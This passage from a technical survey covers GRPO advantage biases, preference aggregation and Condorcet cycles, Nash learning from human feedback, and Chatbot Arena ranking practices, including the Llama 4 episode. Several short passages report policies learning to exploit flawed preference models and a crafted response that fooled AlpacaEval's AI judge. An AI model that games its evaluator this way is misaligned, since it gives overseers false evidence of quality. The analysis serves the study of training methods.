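where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the mean of the other answers. Those answers don't depend on answer $i$, so subtracting their mean has no effect on average. It amounts to pushing every possible answer up or down by the same amount, which does nothing because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The average update (the expected gradient) therefore points in the same direction as it would with the raw scores, and is only smaller by the factor $1 - 1/G$, or seven eighths in a group of eight.

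GRPO reinforces the best of a group of bad answers because raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the average as much as raising one from 0.9 to 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores would also favour that answer. In StarCraft or Go, whether a move wins depends on the opponent, which can lead to strategic cycles. When a program checks the answers in GRPO, the other answers affect an answer's advantage but not its score, so they can't create such a cycle. A judge that scored answers by comparing them could make cycles possible again.

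Dividing by the spread does change what the model learns, because it gives some questions more weight than others. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the spread in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that each question contributes to training in proportion to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it, as in GRPO (2026).

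| Chance of solving the question | Contribution without division | Contribution with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 60% |
| 1% | 4% | 20% |

The table expresses each contribution as a share of what a 50% question contributes. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way as very hard ones. On about 216,000 mathematics problems, with difficulty judged by another model's success rates, the division raised the share of training devoted to extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Whether the extra weight is harmful depends on whether rare successes and failures are worth learning from.

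If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of eight, this would happen for 44% of those mathematics problems, so developers often discard such groups or filter the questions beforehand. *LongZero* (2026), for example, keeps a question only if the model has given both right and wrong answers to it, which left 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another.

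Discarding uniform groups distorts the estimates in those that remain. Suppose the model solves a question 10% of the time and writes eight answers. All eight are wrong in 43% of groups. The average success rate over all groups is 10%, but over the groups with at least one right and one wrong answer it is

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.1^8}{1 - 0.9^8 - 0.1^8} \approx 0.18.$$

The question looks nearly twice as easy as it is. An easy question looks harder than it is for the same reason.

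### Two proposed corrections

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that this distortion occurs whenever the true success rate isn't exactly one half. They conclude that training rewards right answers to hard questions too little and penalizes wrong answers to easy questions too little. To correct this, they compare each question with the model's recent success rate. They give right answers more weight and wrong answers less on questions that are harder than usual, and do the reverse on easier ones.

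They added this weighting to GRPO and two related methods, and trained three models with each. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. Most of its gain on one benchmark came from the harder problems.

The gains support the new weights more strongly than they support the explanation for them. A uniform group has zero advantages, so it adds nothing to the update whether the developer keeps it or not. In the example with a 10% success rate, the average advantage of a right answer in the kept groups is 0.79, which is seven eighths of the ideal 0.9. That factor is harmless because it applies to every answer. Wrong answers get −0.17 in the kept groups instead of −0.1, but they get 0 in the others, so their overall average is also seven eighths of the ideal. Without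 division by the spread, then, the biased estimates do not turn the average update in a wrong direction, and the new weights may help simply by making the model learn more from rare successes. Filtering questions permanently is different, because a hard question that happens to fail the filter never returns.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO rewards failures. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In one case the model picked the wrong solution and received −1, but the group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave the wrong answer a positive advantage of 0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

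CoRPO replaces the group mean with a minimum acceptable score whenever the mean is lower. With a minimum of 0, the failed answer above gets −1. Once the group mean rises above the minimum, CoRPO works like GRPO. Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and mathematics and tested each on both. The figures are average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
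|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

GRPO did better on the kind of task used in training, and CoRPO did slightly better on the other kind, though in one case by only 0.2 points. Rewarding the milder failures doesn't explain the difference by itself, because a fixed baseline cancels on average just as the group mean does. On questions the model nearly always gets wrong, both methods therefore update the model in much the same direction on average, before any division by the spread, but their individual updates differ. Early in CoRPO's training, most of the learning came from suppressing bad answers, and Garg and colleagues attribute the better transfer to these more cautious updates.

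Neither correction helps when answers are scored only as right or wrong and every answer is wrong. In that case, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has the model write about 20 more answers with more randomness and trains on any correct ones. This raised the average score over four benchmarks that combine images and mathematics from 54.2 with GRPO to 55.1.

### When every answer is right

If the score depends only on whether an answer is correct, the model learns nothing from a group of correct answers. Developers often add a small bonus for something else, such as tidy formatting. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and tidy formatting earns another 0.01. If every answer in the group is correct, only the formatting bonus can vary, and dividing by the spread can turn that 0.01 difference into a large training signal.

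| Group of four | Scores | Advantage of the best answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| All right, one well formatted | 1.01, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the formatting as strongly as it did the right answer, although the formatting bonus is a hundredth the size of the reward for the right answer. The same would happen with a small bonus for brevity, or with a judge that gives slightly higher scores to longer answers. Without dividing by the spread, the best answer's advantage would be 0.75 in one group and 0.0075 in the other. Implementations usually add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, but this reduces the effect only if the constant isn't much smaller than the spread.

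GRPO also has a length bias, because the standard version divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two right answers in a mixed group have 100 and 400 tokens, they get the same advantage, but each token of the short one gets four times the weight. As *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains, this favours short right answers and also long wrong ones, whose penalty is spread over more tokens. The bias can't affect a group in which every answer has the same score, since all the advantages are zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length in open-source versions of PPO, which doesn't score answers against a group. The bias therefore comes from how the software averages over tokens, not from the relative reward.

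## Preferences that conflict or form cycles

Preference data usually combine the choices of many people, and people disagree. Training a reward model reduces their conflicting choices to a single score for each answer.

### How one score summarises a disagreement

Suppose five annotators compare three answers to a question, called B, R and X. Three rank them B, R, X and the other two rank them R, X, B. Each cell gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

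| | Against B | Against R | Against X | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| X | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers B to R, but R has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to X. Without X, B would lead R by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding X therefore changes which answer ranks first, even though nobody prefers X to R and no annotator has changed their mind about B and R.

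Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use this example to criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with a reward model. They note that RLHF in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. R gets 7 points, B gets 6 and X gets 2, the same order as their average win rates.

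The Bradley-Terry model follows this order because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo ratings settle under the same condition. If annotators compare every pair equally often, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins ends up with the higher score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for X. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer R to B, but only 40% do.

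Uneven sampling can reverse the result. If annotators compared B with R more than twice as often as they compared each of them with X, the fitted model would put B first, even with the same five rankings.

In voting theory, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two relative to each other. The Borda count and reward models that follow it both violate this condition.

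One can still defend R as the better choice because it is a reasonable compromise. All five annotators rank it first or second, while two of them rank B last. The dependence on X is harder to defend, because the answers in a preference dataset often depend on which models the developer had at hand, which has nothing to do with whether people prefer B or R.

### When majorities form a cycle

In this example, the majority preferences put B first, R second and X third. Scores that match this order exist, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't find them. In other cases, no scores can match the majority preferences. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle.

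Every answer in the cycle has an average win rate of one half, so the Bradley-Terry model scores them equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably give one answer a slightly higher score. The language model would then learn to favour that answer for no good reason.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle makes this impossible because each answer in it would need a higher score than the next, and so a higher score than itself. If there is no cycle, one can sort the answers by majority preference and score them in that order.

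Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many possible answers. If three annotators each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) form a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so three annotators ranking them at random would produce about 6.7 cycles on average. The researchers prove that, for any fixed number of three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

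The proof assumes either that all rankings are equally likely or that annotators follow what the paper calls the Luce model. In that model, each answer has a positive weight between fixed limits. An annotator builds a ranking from the top down, picking each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that an annotator ranks one answer above another then follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the weights as scores.

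For a given set of answers with different weights, a large enough group of annotators would almost certainly rank them in order of weight, and the cycles would disappear. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is asked about more and more answers, many of which must be nearly equal in quality, rather than because of a lasting conflict of values.

Cycles might be rarer in real populations than the theorem suggests, because some answers are plainly better than others. But they might be more common if people fall into camps like those of Ana, Bob and Carla, in which case asking more people would not help.

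A cycle among mediocre answers also matters little if there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer. Under the same assumptions about rankings, Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators and $n$ answers, the probability shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Cycles in a single AI judge

Developers increasingly use a language model to choose between answers, and a single model's choices can contradict each other even when no votes are combined. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had AI judges compare every pair in sets of four answers and counted the sets that contained a cycle, which they call the Cycle Incidence Rate. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. The last column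 gives the rate for a judge that decides every comparison by coin toss.

| What was counted | Share with a cycle | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of four answers | 5.0% (GPT-5.2) to 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 62.5% |
| Sets of three summaries | 0.8% to 4.1% | 25% |
| Documents with eight summaries | 33% to 67% | nearly 100% |

The last two rows describe the same experiment. Eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, so even a judge that rarely contradicts itself will often do so at least once per document. Violation rates also vary with the material and the judge. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

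A judge's cycle rate also depends on its prompt. In *Voting with the Graph*, the rate for one judge, Qwen3-32B, ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four prompts. The judge was least accurate with the prompt that produced the fewest cycles, at 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for the prompt that produced the most. A cautious prompt leads the judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that could form a cycle, so a low cycle rate alone does not show that a judge is good.

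### Noise or structure

A judge that finds three answers about equally good may produce a cycle by chance and a different result the next time. Another judge might produce the same cycle every time. Averaging repeated verdicts would remove the chance cycles but not the stable ones.

*Voting with the Graph* assumes that cycles come mainly from random error. The simulations used to support its method started with a true ranking and added random mistakes, so every simulated cycle was noise. The researchers acknowledge that real preferences can also be cyclic, for instance when answers excel in different respects.

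Counting cycles doesn't show whether a judge's preferences are stable, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains. A judge that invented a new random ranking each time would never produce a cycle, although its verdicts would be noise. It is also possible for a judge to make the same cyclic choices every time and so be perfectly repeatable. The researchers tested three models on deciding who should get housing or emergency care first. Llama produced the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs.

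Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to remove the cycles, then compared the resulting rankings with human ones. Agreement improved for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. With only eight summarisation systems to rank, each change came from a single pair swapping places. They conclude that the cycles were sparse noise. The test is too small to rule out some structure, but it provides no evidence that the cycles held useful information.

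Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated each comparison with different wordings, both orders of presentation and random labels. In nearly every case, they rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a single ranking with independent random errors. This held even when the wording and order were fixed.

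Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Under a single noisy ranking, A should beat C at least 70% of the time, so this pattern fails the test. But it contains no cycle, and a reward model could still put the three items in the right order. Some failures were real cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

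Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. If the model draws on different rankings in different runs, adding up its choices can create a Condorcet cycle, just as adding up votes can. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, which usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

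A model with several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values, since some models also needed more than one ranking for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which is better described as persistent confusion about Denver. The researchers also note that correlated errors could look like multiple rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

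The clearest disagreement was among people's answers to the moral dilemmas. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives. Giving each character in a dilemma a single score would hide this split.

Cycles in test data can also come from how the dataset was built rather than from any judge's preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) created its cyclic dataset by switching criteria between pairs, for example comparing A with B on honesty but B with C on helpfulness. A preference model that does well on such data can represent cycles, but that isn't evidence that cycles are common.

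### A policy that no rival beats

Instead of scoring answers, one can treat them as moves in a game. Two players each give an answer to the same prompt, and the payoff to each is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The goal is a policy $\pi^*$ that no rival policy $\pi$ beats on average:

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

This policy may have to choose at random, as the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors does. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. In machine learning, training towards it is called Nash learning from human feedback, after a method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023.

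For the five annotators, the policy always answers B, with or without X. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each answer a third of the time. The result is less obvious when the majorities differ in size, for example when 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

| Answer | Average win rate | Share of answers under the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20% |
| B | 0.4 | 20% |
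| C | 0.5 | 60% |

The Borda count would choose A, largely because A beats B by a wide margin. But a model that always answered A would lose to C in 60% of comparisons. The lottery picks C most often because C beats A, and it includes enough A and B that no answer beats the lottery on average.

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it mixes answers when preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. Their theorem limits this advantage to those cases, since the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the example with five annotators, a 60% majority would therefore determine every response, and the two annotators who put B last would never see the answer they prefer.

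Randomising is also questionable for some prompts. A mixture of answers may be sensible when the prompt asks for a joke or an opinion, but if a judge's preferences are cyclic because of errors about Denver's population, mixing the answers it prefers would only reproduce those errors.

### Rewarding win rates against the model's own samples

A language model has far too many possible answers to list in a table, so training has to approximate the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues proposed a simple method in 2024, which Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, use to train a model. For each prompt, the model writes $N$ answers and a judge compares every pair. Each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others:

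$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

At any one moment, this is a Borda count over the model's own samples, and it depends on irrelevant answers in the same way. But the samples change as the model learns. Suppose the model starts by giving B, R and X equally often, and each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e$ to the power of its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The win rates below count a comparison between identical answers as half a win.

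| Updates | Share of B / R / X | Win rate of B | Win rate of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 / 33 / 33% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 39 / 44 / 17% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 56 / 42 / 2% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 77 / 22 / 0.2% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 96 / 4 / under 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Training favours R at first because R easily beats X. Once X makes up less than 20% of the samples, B has the higher win rate, and the model gradually moves to B. A reward model fitted once to the original comparisons would have kept favouring R.

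When preferences form a cycle and there is no pull towards a reference policy, the latest policy keeps cycling, like the rock-paper-scissors learner. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that such a pull makes the latest policy converge here too. Developers normally deploy a single saved version of the model, so they depend on the pull or on cycles being weak.

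The method can also learn only about answers the model writes, so an answer that would beat all the current ones gets no reward if the model never produces it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify this lack of exploration as a key obstacle. They added a term that pushes the model to explore, and report consistent improvements over the other RLHF and Nash methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

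### Training results and their controls

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model at summarising text. Most later experiments also reported gains, but they usually changed more than how cycles are treated.

Sutawika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in 18 languages. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini compared them using an English reference solution. Each answer's reward added its win rate in these comparisons to automatic checks of the answer, format and language. They trained a control model with the same checks but no judge.

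| Test | Accuracy with checks only | Accuracy with checks and win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 65.3% | 72.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 44.5% | 56.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2% | 67.5% |
| General knowledge | 53.2% | 50.8% |

The training problems were mathematical, so the judge improved performance on the kind of task the model practised and slightly hurt it on the others. Because the control had no judge, the gain could come from the extra information in the reference solutions. The gain therefore doesn't show that win rates were a better reward than separate scores from the same judge would have been.

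*Voting with the Graph* made that comparison by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model scored 51.6 when its reward was the win rate and 48.4 when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test, separate scoring did better, 7.93 to 7.58. A smaller model trained with a related algorithm also did better on Arena-Hard with win rates and on MT-Bench with separate scores.

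The researchers also tested a reward that removes the verdicts that cause cycles before scoring the answers. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 52.9, with standard deviations of about 1 over five runs. The smaller model gained only 0.6 points. If cycles were seriously misleading the training, removing them would probably have helped more.

Tsai and colleagues tested a practical version of another Nash method, direct Nash optimisation. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers, an annotator model rated them alongside an answer from a stronger teacher, and the model trained with DPO on pairs whose ratings were far apart. The team measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of one reference model and corrects for length. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter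 Mistral model rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

These gains provide little evidence about cycles, because the annotator gave each answer a numerical rating. Numbers always form an order, so a round of training could never contain a cyclic preference among its rated answers. Removing the teacher's answers, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or using only pairs in which the teacher won each lowered performance by 6 to 10 points. The results also come from single runs. AI judges tend to favour models trained on their own output, and GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the samples and judged the final test. When open models from the students' own families served as annotators, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%.

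AlpacaEval is a poor test of Nash learning's main promise because it compares a model with only one reference opponent, whereas the equilibrium is not supposed to lose to any opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when an AI judge compared every pair of models, the resulting ranking matched human votes better than AlpacaEval's did. A more direct test would be to train new policies to beat the finished model according to the judge and measure how often they win, as researchers do with Go programs.

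### Rare cycles and exploitable judges

If one judge's preferences are nearly free of cycles, a single score per answer may lose very little. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a preference model that adds a cyclic part to an ordinary score, using the decomposition that Balduzzi and colleagues proved for games. On RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the model improved on those with only one of the two parts, by 1.23% with Gemma-2B. The gain is small, but most questions on that test ask for the one good answer among four, so the test would reveal little about cycles even if they were common among people.

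The example of B and R contains no cycle, so the low cycle rates of AI judges don't resolve the objection based on it. The problem comes from fitting average win rates when people disagree, and it can occur even if every annotator and every majority is consistent. The rates for single judges also don't show how often majorities of people would form cycles. A developer who trains on one AI judge has less reason to worry about either problem than one who combines the choices of thousands of people.

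Nash learning also inherits the errors of its judge, which is usually a preference model trained on a limited number of human choices. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that Nash methods treat this model as fixed, while the policy can learn to produce answers that the model overrates. The resulting policy is unbeatable only when judged by the preference model.

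Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found such an error in self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a Nash method that sets how much more likely an answer should become from its estimated win rate. The preference model often gave one of two nearly identical answers an extreme chance of winning. SPPO then trained the language model hard on differences that meant nothing, and its test scores declined over the course of training. Their remedy moves the win rate $P$ towards one half as the similarity $S$ of the two answers approaches 1:

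$$P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A 95% win rate between two answers with a similarity of 0.9 thus becomes 54.5%. This adjustment, combined with a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, prevented the decline. With both, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Judges also make errors that don't involve similar answers. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a program gave the same specially crafted response to every AlpacaEval question and achieved a win rate of 86.5%. If a judge preferred such a response to every other answer, that response would be the Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy would always give it.

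Formenti and colleagues propose using the same competitive pressure to find these errors. They train several preference models on the same data, then train two language models to compete. One tries to write an answer on which the preference models agree, and the other sees it and tries to write a rival answer on which they disagree as much as possible. People could then label the disputed pairs. In small experiments with a synthetic source of true preferences, the trained pair found more comparisons where the preference models disagreed strongly and the verdict was wrong than untrained models did. The method can miss errors that all the preference models share, because those cause no disagreement.

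## Chatbot Arena: ranking models against a changing pool

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The project started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and its operators have used the names LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that billions of dollars of investment are now evaluated on its scores.

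The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and reports the scores on an Elo-like scale. Unlike plain win rates, these scores account for each opponent's strength. They also let the site compare models that were never paired, through opponents they have in common.

Developers can respond to the ranking in two ways, although no training algorithm adjusts a model after each vote. They can select a model by submitting several finished variants and releasing the one that scores best, or they can train a model using the site's prompts, answers or votes.

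### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many variants on the site under false names. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could withdraw a variant and leave its score unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

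This kind of selection raises a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant exactly matches its opponents in strength, and ignore ties. After 1,000 votes, a variant's measured win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest score.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
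|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

New votes gradually remove this excess. If the early votes stay in the calculation, the 22-point excess from testing 27 variants shrinks to 11 points after another 1,000 votes and to about 2 after 9,000.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is noise. That is true, but a developer that needs to publish only one score can pick the higher one. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how much visitors liked them, which more votes would not remove.

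The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. LMArena calculates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table, which ignores ties. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores. The simulation therefore can't show how much Meta gained, because that depends on private scores they did not have.

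LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is reasonable where the variants really differ, although "best" here means the one the site's visitors like most.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every result and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several private variants, and Arena promises to give them the results privately. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has labelled the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model collects enough votes after release. The new votes help correct the score of a variant that did well by luck, but a developer can still choose the variant that visitors prefer.

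### Training on Arena prompts

Developers also receive data from the site, because a company that runs its own model can record every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% total for those last two groups. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors.

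Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only that data's share of the training set. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts from the site. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

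| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena replies that this is not a gain on Chatbot Arena, because the test uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. Feuer and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that such judges weight style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety, so the model may partly have learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

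This experiment involved training and no selection among variants, but the model learned by imitating example answers, without votes as a reward. The result shows that training on similar prompts helps on a test drawn from the same source, which would also be true with an absolute reward. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the gain was narrow, although a multiple-choice test would probably miss a general improvement in writing answers.

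### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors' votes also depend on how an answer looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control, which estimates the effect of style together with the strength of each model. The predicted log-odds that model A beats model B become

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k ,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect. Each difference is taken relative to the total for both answers before rescaling. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore count as very different in length, while answers of 500 and 520 count as nearly the same.

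The estimated effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled features have a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the votes between equally strong models, equivalent to an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The same difference in lists would raise the win rate to only 51%.

Controlling for all four features dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it includes the reasoning, and then the correction removes some real quality along with the style.

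The list of features also has to be complete. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added tone and the number of emojis. Length still had by far the largest effect, but a cheerful tone also won votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, before any adjustment for other differences. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own.

These estimates describe what voters reward and do not show that any developer selected or trained a model for it. *From Lists to Emojis* provides evidence on training. It found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biased data can create a significant bias even when it makes up less than 1% of the total.

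### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 with a second-place Arena ranking, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The version of Maverick that people could download was a different one, and it entered the ranking in 32nd place about a week after the launch, The Decoder (2025) reported.

LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the released model lacked this expressive style. Meta had called the ranked model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement reprinted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should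 have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted by Willison).

Zuckerberg's account makes this the clearest case of a developer changing a model to suit the ranking, not just choosing among finished variants. Meta had tested 27 private variants, so selection may also have contributed to the result. Zuckerberg did not say how the tuning worked, and nothing here shows whether Meta trained on Arena votes.

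With style control, the experimental model fell only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting, at least as LMSYS measured them, seem to explain a small part of the gap to 32nd place. Tone may explain more, since the model dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues also controlled for tone. Ranks are a rough guide, though, because many models have nearly equal scores.

The site now lists a model at launch, before its general release, only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

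### Retired models and changing prompts

Arena's pool changes as the site adds new models and retires old ones. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also changed. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

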